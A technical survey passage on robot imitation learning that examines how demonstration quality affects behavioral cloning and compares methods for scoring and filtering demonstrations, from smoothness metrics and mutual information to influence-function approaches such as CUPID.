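Human demonstrators change their behavior as they record more demonstrations, while scripted noise keeps the same distribution. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded a person steering simulated robots by keyboard through tasks with hazards. They used several methods to train policies on 40, 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations, and measured how often the policies broke safety rules they had not been given.

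Larger datasets made some methods less safe. In a task where a car pushes a box, SafeQIL's safety cost rose from 57 with 40 demonstrations to 100 with 160, then fell to 77 with 320. At the same dataset sizes, the cost of a method that rewards the policy for resembling the demonstrations rose from 88 to 148, then fell to 125. In a navigation task, SafeQIL's cost was 34 with 40 demonstrations and 44 with 320.

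Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that the demonstrator's strategy drifted over several days of recording, so that later demonstrations conflicted with earlier ones. Training separately on the early and late sessions would be one way to test this hypothesis. The demonstrator never broke a safety rule and earned slightly more reward in the larger datasets, so the demonstrator gap did not grow. If the extra data did harm, it did so by widening the learning gap.

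The evidence for harm is uneven. One competing method halved its safety cost in the pushing task with 320 demonstrations, and SafeQIL doubled its reward in the navigation task with 160 while its safety cost stayed the same. Each result comes from three training runs, some of which differed widely. None of the methods is plain BC, because all also learn by trial and error in the simulator.

*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* provides a cleaner test with BC. The study trained BC-RNN policies on 12 to 100 Square demonstrations from robomimic's two better operators, its two worse operators, or both. It scored each policy's final checkpoint instead of its best one. With a 25-second limit, it took 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the worse operators to match the better operators' data. With a 100-second limit, the ratio fell to 1.11, so most of the disadvantage on this task came from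 slowness.

The ratio of bad to good demonstrations needed for equal performance did not shrink as the datasets grew. This is compatible with noise that makes the correct actions harder to estimate. If one group's actions have 1.55 times the variance, it takes 1.55 times as many to reach the same error at any dataset size. A systematic error would make the ratio grow, because beyond some point no number of bad demonstrations can match the good ones. One analysis suggests that the ratio grew by about 31% between 12 and 100 demonstrations, with a 95% interval from 5% to 68%, but in another evaluation a constant ratio predicted the results at larger sizes better than a changing one.

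Mixing the two groups' demonstrations made them less useful. If each demonstration were as useful in the mixture as it is among others from its own group, a half-and-half dataset would need 1.22 times as many demonstrations as one from the better operators. It needed 13% more than that, whatever the time limit. Weighting every demonstration equally in training, so that long ones no longer counted for more, did not eliminate this difference. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds to finish, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for policies trained on the worse operators' demonstrations alone.

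Mixing data hurt performance even when it came from the two better operators. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on data from one of them did better than policies trained on an equal mix of both. The difference in log-odds was 0.60, which would raise a success rate from 40% to about 55%.

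## Scoring demonstrations without running the policy

A filter needs a scorer, a method that gives each demonstration, or part of one, a quality score. The least demanding scorers use only the recordings, so they need no robot time, and some need no training either. They score demonstrations on traits that tend to accompany good ones, such as speed, smoothness or consistency, rather than on a policy's success rate.

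Researchers test these scorers by comparing the scores with people's quality labels and by training policies on the demonstrations left after filtering. In the six-operator robomimic data, the labels are 3 for better operators, 2 for okay operators and 1 for worse operators. Removing half of the data at random leaves an average label of about 2, while the best possible removal leaves an average of 2.67. All of an operator's demonstrations share one label, so the labels can't show whether a scorer recognizes a weak operator's best attempt.

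### Success and length

The simplest filter keeps only attempts that completed the task, on the assumption that successful attempts consist mostly of good actions. Kulkarni and colleagues cite SayCan, a project that connected a language model to a robot. Its engineers collected 276,000 autonomous attempts and kept 12,000 after success checks and human review. A success filter removes nothing from the six-operator Square data, where every attempt succeeded. It would also have removed the failed attempts that Rahmatizadeh and colleagues kept, some of which showed the person trying to correct a mistake.

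A length filter keeps the demonstrations with the fewest steps, on the assumption that skilled people waste less time. This works well on robomimic, where the weaker operators were also slower. But when the task is to fit a nut onto a peg, a demonstration may be long because the nut started far from the peg or at an awkward angle. Removing such demonstrations leaves the policy with fewer examples of the hardest starting positions.

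### Smoothness

Skilled reaching movements are smooth. A common way to measure roughness is to square the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and add it up over the movement. Tremor, hesitation and sudden corrections all increase the total.

Jerk also depends heavily on speed. For the smoothest movement over a distance D in time T, starting and ending at rest, the total squared jerk is 720·D²/T⁵. Moving at half the speed divides it by 32, so a jerk filter can rank a slow operator above an equally steady fast one. Kulkarni and colleagues add that jerk scores are sensitive to measurement noise and penalize the abrupt changes that occur whenever the gripper touches an object. They propose two alternatives.

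Spectral arc length (SAL) comes from rehabilitation medicine. It starts from the gripper's speed at each step. A Fourier transform splits this signal into slow and fast oscillations and gives the amplitude of each. SAL is the length of the curve that plots the logarithm of the amplitude, L, against the frequency, f, with a minus sign in front:

SAL = −Σₖ √( (fₖ − fₖ₋₁)² + (Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁)² )

SAL scores closer to zero mean smoother movement. In a smooth movement, the amplitude falls steeply after the lowest frequencies, which keeps the curve short. However, the formula has one term per frequency, and longer recordings contain more frequencies. For purely random jitter, doubling the number of steps makes the curve about twice as long, so SAL also partly measures the recording's length.

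Trajectory-envelope distance (TED) makes allowance for contact. Kulkarni and colleagues split each demonstration wherever the gripper gains or loses contact with an object. They fit each part with a Bézier curve, a smooth curve that a few control points define. They then align the recorded movement with the smooth version and average the distance between them:

TED = (1/|P|) Σ √( ‖x − x̃‖² + (0.25·θ)² )

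Here P is the set of aligned pairs, x and x̃ are the recorded and smoothed positions, and θ is the angle between the recorded and smoothed orientations. A low score means a smooth movement. Fitting each phase separately reduces the penalty for a sudden stop at a grasp.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained diffusion policies on the smoothest robomimic demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

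| Demonstrations | Kept | All data | SAL | TED |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transport, six operators | 50 of 300 | 39 | 55 | 46 |
| Transport, better operators | 25 of 50 | 42 | 54 | 36 |
| Square, six operators | 50 of 300 | 76 | 72 | 75 |
| Square, better operators | 50 of 100 | 78 | 82 | 82 |
| Tool Hang, expert | 100 of 200 | 63 | 71 | 58 |

On the six-operator Transport data, SAL raised the success rate by 16 points using a sixth of the demonstrations. SAL beat training on all the data in four of the five cases, and TED in two. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that SAL suits tasks with a lot of free movement, such as Transport, and TED suits tasks that need precise contact. Tool Hang doesn't fit this explanation, because it requires precise insertion but SAL helped and TED hurt performance.

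The scores carry information about quality. On the better operators' Square data, a policy trained on the smoother half, as measured by TED, succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 47% for one trained on the rougher half. On the mixed Square data, filtering did not raise the success rate but saved computation. The policy trained on filtered data reached 75% success after about 40,000 training steps, while the policy trained on all 300 demonstrations needed about 450,000.

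The smooth demonstrations in the real block-pushing test were selected using TED. Selecting 100 or 50 of the 200 demonstrations with SAL worked about as well, reaching 84%, but selecting 150 reached only 72%. Both measures also rated demonstrations recorded by guiding the arm by hand as the smoothest, followed by those recorded with virtual-reality controllers and then with a SpaceMouse, a desktop device for steering in three dimensions. The policies' success rates followed the same order.

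The noise-floor argument for smoothness concerns random variation, so it doesn't cover smooth mistakes. An operator who moves smoothly but opens the gripper too early on every attempt will pass either test. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth demonstration can still be poor, and that TED may penalize abrupt movements that a task requires.

### Total spectral power

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, apply the Fourier transform to the gripper's position instead of its speed. They add up the power at every frequency Ω in all three directions d:

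W = Σ_d Σ_Ω |X_d(Ω)|²

Demonstrations with the lowest W rank highest. The idea is that oscillations and abrupt corrections add power at high frequencies.

But the formula gives high frequencies no extra weight. By Parseval's theorem, the power summed over all frequencies equals the number of steps T times the sum of the squared positions:

W = T · Σₜ ‖xₜ‖² = T² · (average squared distance of the gripper from the origin)

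If the gripper works half a meter from the origin of the coordinate system, 5 millimeters of jitter raises W by about 0.01%, while doubling the number of steps quadruples it. So W mostly measures the number of steps in a demonstration, unless the researchers' code rescales the positions in a way the formula omits. They compared W with jerk and with path length, the distance the gripper travels, but not with the number of steps.

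W worked well on their data, whatever it measures. After they removed half of the robomimic demonstrations, the average label of the rest was 2.53 for the soda can task and 2.47 for Square. The averages were 2.67 and 2.64, almost the best possible, on Layman2, a dataset from 15 novices whose recordings are longer and contain more trial and error.

The policies improved most on the novices' data. With exact positions, filtering raised success from 31% to 86% on the can task and from 44% to 79% on Square. On robomimic's Square data, success went from 87% to 90% with exact positions and from 87% to 85% with images. These policy tests lack a comparison with random removal, but it is unlikely to produce gains as large as those on Layman2.

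Sojib and colleagues also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot arm to open a microwave. Each person gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the researchers used to fine-tune π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy. Keeping only the 60% of demonstrations with the lowest W raised average success from 15% to 38%. For one participant, success rose only from 10% to 15%, although filtering that person's data with DemInf, which scores demonstrations by predictability, gave 35%. Each figure comes from 20 rollouts, so the results for individual participants are uncertain.

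### Action variance among similar states

Movement scorers score each demonstration separately, so they can't detect when two smooth, quick operators acted differently in the same situation. Scorers based on predictability compare demonstrations with one another, on the assumption that good demonstrators act alike in similar states.

Belkhale and colleagues measure this with action variance. For each recorded step, they collect all steps whose states lie within a distance ε of its state s. If ā(s) is the average action in that cluster and |D| is the total number of recorded steps, then

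action variance = (1/|D|) Σ ‖a − ā(s)‖²

They calculated it for the single expert and the three operator groups in robomimic, and trained BC policies on each dataset.

| Demonstrators | Square: variance | Steps | Success | Can: variance | Steps | Success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert | 0.073 | 150 | 58% | 0.051 | 115 | 96% |
| Better | 0.062 | 190 | 36% | 0.066 | 140 | 56% |
| Okay | 0.099 | 250 | 12% | 0.079 | 180 | 40% |
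| Worse | 0.061 | 350 | 2% | 0.063 | 300 | 22% |

Average length ranks the groups correctly on both tasks, but action variance does not. On Square, the worse operators had the lowest variance of all, despite using different grips. Once one gripper is at the handle and another is at the far edge, their states are no longer similar, so they fall into different clusters. The conflict then doesn't show up in the variance, even though a policy has to choose between the two strategies.

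Slowness may also have lowered the worse operators' variance. They took almost twice as many steps as the better group, so their commands were probably smaller, and halving every command divides the variance by four. Sparse data can also look consistent because its clusters are small. A step with no neighbors is its own average and adds nothing to the variance, and some neighbors are adjacent moments of the same recording.

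The opposite error occurs at a fork, where action variance is high even if every route works.

### Mutual information

Low variance alone is a poor goal, because an operator who never moves has none. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, avoid this with DemInf, which scores demonstrations by the mutual information between states S and actions A:

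I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the entropy of the actions across the whole dataset, and H(A | S) is the entropy that remains once the state is known. The score is high when the actions vary overall but the state predicts them well.

In a task with two equally common states, each calling for a different action, a reliable operator scores 0.69 nats of mutual information, because the actions vary and the state completely determines them. An operator who is right 80% of the time in each state scores 0.19. One who always takes the same action is perfectly predictable but scores zero. Mutual information is therefore higher for recordings in which the operator encounters varied states and responds predictably to each.

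Estimating mutual information from a few hundred demonstrations is hard, especially with camera images. DemInf first trains two variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into a short list of numbers. One compresses the states and the other the actions, which are short chunks in some of the tests. The rest of the calculation uses distances between these compressed points:

1. For each recorded pair of state and action, find the k-th nearest other pair. The distance between two pairs is the larger of their state distance and their action distance.
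2. Count the states that lie within this distance of the pair's state (n_s), and the actions that lie within it of the pair's action (n_a).
3. Give the pair the score −ψ(n_s + 1) − ψ(n_a + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which grows much like a logarithm.
4. Average the scores over the demonstration, after limiting extreme values.

If operators act consistently, most recordings with a similar state also have a similar action, so the k-th match is close and n_s is small. If operators conflict, the search has to go farther to find k pairs that match in both state and action, and n_s grows because the wider search includes many states with different actions. Raising n_s from 5 to 50 lowers a step's score by about 2.2.

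Hejna and colleagues tested DemInf on the six-operator robomimic data with image-based policies. Filtering raised success on the Can task by more than 10 points compared with training on all the data. On the Square task, DemInf was the only scorer they tested whose selection did better than the full dataset.

Hejna and colleagues also recorded two tasks on a real robot arm, deliberately making mistakes in half of the demonstrations. In the dish-rack task, DemInf separated the good demonstrations from the bad ones as well as the labels did. In the pen-in-cup task, training on the 30 demonstrations DemInf chose worked much better than training on a random 30, but training on all 60 worked slightly better still. They think this harder task required more data for learning to interpret the images, even if the quality was poor.

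DemInf can give a high score to a demonstration with long pauses, because staying still is easy to predict in that state. The pauses raise the demonstration's average score over steps even though the robot makes no progress. The action entropy term, H(A), doesn't prevent this because it is calculated over the whole dataset, which still contains plenty of movement. Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses and failed attempts before scoring. They also calculate all scores only once, although removing one demonstration changes how predictable the others are.

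Unlike simple variance, DemInf can tolerate more than one strategy. *Good in Bad (GiB)* describes a test in which a robot had to lift a pot. Operators gripped the left handle in 20 demonstrations, gripped the right handle in another 20, and made errors in the remaining 20. DemInf identified all 20 faulty demonstrations.

### How a network can hide bad data

Another way to find inconsistent demonstrations is to train a BC policy on the full dataset and remove the demonstrations with the highest loss. This assumes that the network learns what most demonstrators do and predicts other behavior poorly.

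Suppose nine recordings pass through nearly the same state with the action +1, and a tenth has −1. A network too simple to tell these states apart outputs the average, 0.8. Its squared error is 0.04 on each correct action and 3.24 on the mistake, which makes the mistake easy to spot. A flexible network can use small differences between the states, such as a shadow in the camera image, to output −1 for the tenth recording alone. Every error is then zero, so the loss can't be used to find the mistake.

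Training longer makes this worse, because networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions. But stopping early may not produce the best policy. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, note that BC policies often keep improving as they overfit their data. The best-performing policy may therefore be one whose training loss is a poor measure of data quality.

Engineers can instead score each demonstration with a network that wasn't trained on it. A mistake then can't get a low error because the network memorized it, but demonstrations that use a rare, valid strategy or start from an unusual position also get high errors.

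Disagreement among several policies is an unreliable way to score demonstrations. Hejna and colleagues trained five policies and scored each demonstration by how much their predictions differed, but this did poorly on RoboCrowd, a collection of demonstrations from members of the public. The measure comes from interactive learning, where disagreement marks states in which the robot needs more examples. In a fixed dataset, it can mark either a mistake or a rare but useful example. A score that combined disagreement with loss worked well on the team's two real-robot tasks, where the deliberately bad demonstrations were erratic.

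### Learning which demonstrations to ignore

Noushad Sojib and Momotaz Begum's 2024 method, Behavior Cloning for Error Discovery (BED), has the network learn a weight for each demonstration while it learns to imitate. Every demonstration i has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and a cost eᵢ that measures its inconsistency with the others. The cost has three parts:

- how badly the network predicts the recorded actions;
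- how far the final state lies from the typical final state;
- how far the path lies from the typical path.

The network compares the last two in its own compressed representation of the states. Leaving aside constants, training minimizes

Σᵢ wᵢ · eᵢ + k · ( m·N − Σᵢ wᵢ )²

where N is the number of demonstrations and m is the share that engineers expect to be good. Without the second term, the network could reach zero loss by ignoring everything.

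The weights end up near 0 or 1. Raising wᵢ changes the loss by eᵢ − 2k(m·N − Σw) per unit of weight. The term 2k(m·N − Σw) is the same for every demonstration, so it acts as a threshold. Training raises the weights of demonstrations whose eᵢ is below it and lowers the weights of those whose eᵢ is above it. Once a demonstration's weight reaches zero, the network stops learning from it, so training no longer pushes the network to memorize its mistakes. This partly solves the problem of hidden errors. It can also make an early misjudgment permanent, because the network no longer learns to predict a valid demonstration whose weight has fallen to zero.

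BED assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. If most operators open the gripper too early, the few who wait will look inconsistent and lose their weight. Engineers also have to guess m. In the test with the two pot handles, BED found all the faulty demonstrations, even though it penalizes distance from a typical path. According to *GiB*, the network had learned to represent both grips in much the same way.

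Sojib, Ghattas and Begum (2025), in *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning*, point out that dropping whole demonstrations wastes their good parts. GiB therefore extends BED to segments. A script splits each demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up an object and placing it in a drawer, using cues like the gripper opening. For each subtask, GiB takes the demonstrations that BED accepted and calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of their compressed states z. Every state in every demonstration then gets a Mahalanobis distance:

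d = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

This is the distance from the average, measured relative to how much good demonstrations vary in that direction. GiB averages this distance over each segment and removes a fixed number of segments with the highest averages.

In four simulated tasks with demonstrations from an expert and ordinary users, the average success rate was 65% when training on all the data, 71% after filtering with BED and 73% after filtering with GiB. Removing every demonstration that people had labeled bad also gave 71%. The differences between the filters are small compared with the variation between training runs.

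The gap was larger in the real drawer task, where GiB reached 70% and BED 45%. Two of the researchers recorded 40 good demonstrations and 20 that imitated common user errors. Oddly, training on only the 40 good ones gave 15%, the same as training on all 60. If BED had removed exactly the 20 flawed demonstrations, it should therefore have scored about 15%. Either BED made a different selection that happened to be better, or results vary widely between training runs.

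GiB can misclassify a recovery as an error. In one recording of a coffee-making task, the robot nudged a fallen coffee pod upright. This was useful but rare, so the distance peaked at that moment and declined over the next 200 steps as the attempt returned to normal. A segment made up mostly of such repairs would have a high average distance and might be removed. Repeated attempts can also cause errors in the script that finds the subtasks, because it is written for a fixed number of subtasks.

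### Removing idle steps

Filtering parts of demonstrations instead of whole ones keeps more data. If half of the six-operator Square demonstrations contained a 60-step fumble, dropping those demonstrations would remove half the dataset, while cutting only the fumbles would remove about 11%. The training set would also keep every starting position and the steps in which operators recovered.

The simplest case is an arm that isn't moving. Engineers delete the steps in which the commanded movement is below a set threshold. They assume that a still robot is doing nothing useful. Removing idle periods worked well in Cowling's ball task.

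The rule needs an exception for the gripper. The arm may be still while the fingers close around the nut, so a threshold on arm movement alone would delete the grasp. Tasks that involve waiting need another exception, such as for the pauses in real-world Push-T. Cutting steps also joins moments that were seconds apart, which can mislead a policy that uses history or predicts action chunks. It is safer to keep the whole recording and avoid starting training examples at idle steps.

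### Scoring steps by progress

Fumbles involve movement, so finding them takes a more informative score. Predictability is a poor choice for scoring single steps. Hejna and colleagues found that in the better operators' Square demonstrations, DemInf's step scores were high while the gripper moved freely and lowest around the grasp. The exact moment the fingers will close is harder to predict than the arm's continued motion toward the nut. Removing the least predictable steps would therefore delete the grasp, the most important part of the task, so DemInf averages its scores over whole demonstrations.

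Progress toward the goal is a better guide. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations through Dynamics Evaluation*, Bu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between the gripper's movement and the direction of the target. They treated steps above a chosen angle as noise but kept every grasping step in successful demonstrations. This method requires knowing where the target is, and it wrongly marks detours around obstacles as noise. They used the scores in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, rather than in BC.

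Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, estimate progress from camera images without a known target. They train a network to look at two frames from a demonstration and judge how much time separates them, choosing among five ranges from under half a second to over five seconds. The network learns how far the task usually advances in a given time. SCIZOR then applies it to the start and end of every two-second window:

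score = elapsed time − predicted progress

If an operator spends two seconds missing a grasp, the last frame may look only half a second further along than the first. That two-second window then scores 1.5, the difference between the two times, and higher scores are worse. SCIZOR spreads each window's score over its steps and carries part of it over to later steps. A step's final score is half its own value and half the average for its demonstration.

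A second module compares two-second pieces by their video and actions and deletes near-duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues tested SCIZOR on robomimic's can and Square tasks and on two other collections, Sirius-Fleet and Open X-Embodiment. Sirius-Fleet contains 1,500 recordings in which a policy controlled a real robot and people took over when it got into trouble. Open X-Embodiment pools more than a million recordings from many laboratories, and the policies trained on it were tested on two simulated tasks. The table gives average success rates in percent.

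| Dataset | Data deleted | All data | Random deletion | DemInf | SCIZOR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| robomimic | 29.6 | 57 | 55 | 65 | 62 |
| Sirius-Fleet | 7.9 | 48 | 45 | 59 | 80 |
| Open X-Embodiment | 15.8 | 20 | 21 | – | 28 |

DemInf did better on robomimic, where quality differs mainly from one operator to another. SCIZOR did much better on Sirius-Fleet, where a single recording can contain a policy's mistake and a person's correction. Deleting the whole recording loses the correction, while SCIZOR removed less than a tenth of the data. SCIZOR chose its thresholds by success on robomimic and Open X-Embodiment, not Sirius-Fleet, so its gains on those two may be somewhat optimistic.

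Zhang and colleagues inspected 100 flagged demonstrations each from robomimic and Sirius-Fleet. Most flagged segments showed slow movement, failed grasps, dropped objects, or pauses. Slow movement is often harmless to a policy with enough time, so some of the deleted steps were probably correct.

The quality of the whole demonstration still mattered on the can task, where removing the demonstration average from the score lowered success from 87% to 81%. Success on Square barely changed. A fumble by a generally poor operator may be a sign of smaller errors elsewhere that the progress score doesn't detect.

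Zhang and colleagues want to catch steps that lead to trouble, but their formula adds earlier scores to later steps. This makes the steps right after a failed grasp look worse than they are, and those steps are often the recovery. Filtering is also harder when the policy is trained on action chunks. In the Sirius-Fleet tests, each training example contained ten actions, so deleting the example that starts at a bad step leaves that step's action in the nine examples that start just before it, unless they also score badly.

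Removing duplicates can be harmful. When nine operators act correctly and one makes a mistake, the nine correct actions resemble each other, so deleting near-copies removes mostly correct actions and leaves the mistake as a larger share of the data. On robomimic, removing duplicates alone gave 48% success, compared with 55% for deleting the same amount of data at random. But on Sirius-Fleet, removing duplicates raised success from 48% to 63%, perhaps because the policy's own recordings were more repetitive.

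SCIZOR learns the normal pace from the data, so it assumes most recordings are good. If most operators fumble, it treats their fumbling pace as normal. It also assumes a task advances steadily. A robot that stirs a pot for a minute makes almost no visible progress, so SCIZOR may delete the stirring.

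## Scoring demonstrations by their effect on the policy

Engineers care about speed, smoothness and consistency only because demonstrations with these traits tend to make a robot more successful. A more direct definition of a bad demonstration is one whose removal from the training data would make the policy succeed more often. A demonstration can therefore be good or bad regardless of how fast or smooth it is.

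The most direct way to test a demonstration's effect is to remove it, retrain the policy and compare success rates. Doing this for each of 300 demonstrations takes 300 extra training runs, and most of the differences would be too small to measure. If removing one demonstration raised a success rate of 50% by 0.3 percentage points, engineers would need more than 200,000 rollouts of each policy to distinguish the improvement from chance. Researchers therefore estimate the effects indirectly. Some methods use the outcomes of the policy's rollouts, and others use how well the policy predicts the actions in a few demonstrations known to be good.

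### Learning from the policy's own failures

A strategy that works for a person can fail when a robot imitates it. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, look for such strategies by watching where the trained policy fails. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has six steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and save several checkpoints along the way.
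2. Run each checkpoint and record which rollouts succeed.
3. For every checkpoint except the last, train a small classifier that takes one state from a rollout and predicts whether that rollout succeeded.
4. Test these classifiers on the last checkpoint's rollouts and keep the one with the lowest loss.
5. Apply it to every state in a demonstration. The average predicted probability of success is the demonstration's score.
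6. Remove the demonstrations that score no higher than the average state in the classifier's own training rollouts, then train a new policy on the rest.

Suppose the policy usually drops the nut when it grips a corner. The classifier then gives a low probability of success to states where the gripper is at a corner, so human demonstrations that pass through those states get low scores, even though they all ended with the nut on the peg.

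Chen and colleagues tested this on the Square task by mixing the expert's demonstrations from robomimic with successful scripted ones that gripped the nut by its side or corner. They ran 100 rollouts at each of four checkpoints. Averaged over six mixtures, the success rate rose from 79.9% with all the data to 94.4% after filtering. Adding the policy's successful rollouts to the full set of demonstrations gave 88.2%. Down-weighting demonstrations with a high training loss gave 79.2%, no better than weighting all demonstrations equally.

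Testing the classifiers on another checkpoint's rollouts was important because a classifier can memorize incidental features of the rollouts it learned from. Without this test, average success after filtering was 88.5%. The number of rollouts mattered less. Success was still 92.0% with 10 rollouts from each of the first three checkpoints and 50 from the last.

On four real tasks with ALOHA, a two-armed robot, filtering raised success by 15 to 40 percentage points. In one task the robot picked a strawberry from a crowded platter, and the filter tended to remove demonstrations that approached the strawberry from above instead of from the side. In another task, it removed demonstrations that gripped a marker pen by the edge of its cap. People had succeeded with both of the removed strategies and might not have recognized either as a problem. These real-robot tests compared filtering only with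 training on all the data, not with removing demonstrations at random.

Demo-SCORE needs both successes and failures to learn from. A policy trained to fill a cup with jellybeans never completed the whole task, so Chen and colleagues scored each rollout by the share of five subtasks completed. After filtering, the new policy completed the task 20% of the time.

The classifier learns which states accompany failure, which may not be the states that cause it. If the policy often fails when the nut starts in an awkward position, demonstrations from that position will get low scores, even though the policy needs them most. The classifier also receives no actions, so a wrong action in an ordinary state affects the score only if it leads to states that look different.

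### How influence functions work

Another approach traces the policy's behavior back to individual demonstrations. An influence function estimates how a result would change if training gave one example slightly more weight.

Let θ stand for the network's parameters and ℓ(z) for the loss on example z. In ordinary training, each of the n examples has a weight of 1/n. Now add a tiny extra weight ε to one of them, so that training minimizes

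L(θ) + ε · ℓ(z)

The best parameters shift slightly. Calculus gives the size of the shift per unit of extra weight, without any retraining:

dθ/dε = −C⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) describes how the loss on z changes with each parameter, and the minus sign moves the parameters in the direction that lowers this loss. C is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the total loss. Multiplying by C⁻¹ keeps the movement small in directions of high curvature, where even a small change would make the fit to the other examples much worse.

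For any result f that depends on the parameters, the chain rule then gives

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ C⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Removing z takes away its weight of 1/n, so multiplying the influence by −1/n predicts the effect of removal.

For example, a policy that outputs a single number might be trained with squared error on ten recordings of the same state. Nine have the action +1 and one has −1, so the policy outputs the average, 0.8. The influence of the odd recording on the output is −1.8, so the formula predicts that removing it will raise the output by 0.18, to 0.98. Retraining without it gives 1.0. The prediction is close because removing one recording in ten is a small change.

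### From predictions to success

For filtering, the result f should be the policy's success. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives a successful rollout a return R of +1 and a failed one −1, and defines J as the policy's average return. The formula requires the gradient of J, which can't be computed directly because J depends on the physics of the robot and the objects.

A standard trick from reinforcement learning avoids this problem. J is the sum of p(τ)·R(τ) over all possible rollouts τ, where p(τ) is the probability of a rollout. Because ∇p equals p·∇log p, the gradient of J is the average of R(τ)·∇log p(τ) over rollouts. The logarithm turns p(τ) into a sum of terms for the starting position, the physical transitions and the policy's actions. Only the action terms depend on θ, so

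∇J = average over rollouts of [ R(τ) · Σ ∇log π(a′|s′) ]

where the sum covers the states s′ and actions a′ in the rollout. Engineers can estimate this by running the policy and recording the outcomes. Putting it into the influence formula gives the score of a demonstration ξ with T steps:

score(ξ) = average over rollouts of [ R(τ) · (1/T) · Σ Σ ψ ]

ψ = −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ C⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

The double sum pairs every step of the rollout with every step of the demonstration. Each ψ measures how much the log-probability of the policy's action in the rollout would rise if the demonstrated step were given more weight. A demonstration therefore scores high if it makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely, and low if it does the same for failed ones.

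Suppose extra weight on a demonstration raises the log-probability of two successful rollouts by 3 and 1, and that of two failed rollouts by 1 and 2. The demonstration's score is (3 + 1 − 1 − 2)/4 = 0.25, so it helps slightly. CUPID calculates this score for each demonstration and removes those with the lowest scores.

The Hessian of a large network is too big to compute, so Agia and colleagues compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers with a random projection and estimate the curvature from the compressed gradients. Diffusion policies also have no simple formula for log π(a|s). Replacing it with the training loss worked poorly, because the most influential demonstrated steps rarely resembled the rollout steps. Agia and colleagues instead used the squared size of the noise that the network predicts, for both the rollout and the demonstration. ψ then becomes a kind of similarity between the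 gradients of two steps.

### Success and human quality labels

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on three robomimic tasks, using the six-operator data and 100 rollouts for scoring. They trained diffusion policies that received exact positions. The filtering tests began with a random two-thirds of each task's 300 demonstrations. They also tested selection, in which CUPID starts from a policy trained on a random third and chooses which of the other demonstrations to add. They averaged success over the last ten checkpoints instead of picking the best one.

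The benefit depended heavily on the task:

- **Lift.** A policy trained on all the data already succeeded every time, and about 15% of the data was enough for the same result.
- **Square.** Removing almost any of the demonstrations made the policy worse.
- **Transport.** Filtering clearly improved the policy. The best result came from CUPID-Quality, a variant that gives equal weight to the CUPID score and a measure that penalizes demonstrations with erratic influence scores. With under a third of the original 300 demonstrations, it beat Chi and colleagues' published diffusion policy, which had more than ten times as many parameters.

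Agia and colleagues suggest that filtering helps most on complex tasks that require precision. On easier tasks, a capable policy may perform well despite poor demonstrations, or even learn something useful from them. The evidence comes from three tasks, which are too few to establish this.

DemInf scores demonstrations by how well the state predicts varied actions. The demonstrations it kept had the highest human quality labels, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. When the labels themselves were used as the filter, removing more of the low-rated demonstrations steadily raised the average label, but success fell consistently on two of the three tasks.

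A label describes how well the operator performs the task, but removing low-rated demonstrations also removes the situations they cover. On Square, this loss of coverage apparently outweighed the gain in quality. Hejna and colleagues had found that training on DemInf's selection worked better than training on the full Square dataset, but their policies used camera images, and the same demonstrations can be more useful to one learner than to another.

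Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reached a similar result in *ATHENA*, which extended CUPID's approach to π0, a general-purpose policy with billions of parameters. They trained π0 on 720 demonstrations of six real tasks. Using all the data gave 60.0% success. Using two-thirds of it gave 68.0% when the demonstrations were chosen by influence scores, 50.0% when they were chosen at random and 47.3% when they were chosen by quality ratings. Each figure comes from 150 rollouts, so the gain over using all the data could be due to chance, but the gap between influence scores and quality ratings is much less likely to be. The demonstrations were all of high quality, so there was little difference for the ratings to detect.

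When demonstrations vary more in skill, the higher-quality ones can also be the ones that help the policy succeed. Agia and colleagues trained a real robot arm to tie a rope in a figure-8 pattern, using 160 demonstrations from four levels of quality. The weaker demonstrations progressed unevenly and included retries. CUPID mostly kept the better demonstrations and improved the policy, and CUPID-Quality improved it further. Demo-SCORE discarded some good demonstrations and kept worse ones. It also did poorly on robomimic's mixed data, where successful and failed rollouts pass through similar states.

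### A consistent strategy that fails

The other two real-robot tasks had no poor operators, and every strategy in their demonstrations worked when people recorded it. Each scoring method that relied on rollouts used 25, and each final policy also ran 25 times.

In TuckBox, the robot had to move a box under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the box into place, and in 40 the operator first picked it up and set it down in front of the shelf. Sliding is smoother and takes a single step. For the test, Agia and colleagues changed the box's weight distribution without changing how it looked, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the data always slid the box and always failed.

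DemInf and CUPID-Quality rated the pick-and-place demonstrations lower because they varied more, and policies trained on the demonstrations these two methods selected kept sliding the box. CUPID gave low scores to the demonstrations that led to failed rollouts. The resulting policies succeeded 84% to 88% of the time, about as often as policies trained on demonstrations selected by hand to favor the right strategy. Demo-SCORE could not run because there were no successful rollouts to train its classifier on.

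CUPID had an advantage in this comparison because its 25 rollouts used the altered box. DemInf had only the recordings, which contained no sign that the box's weight would change.

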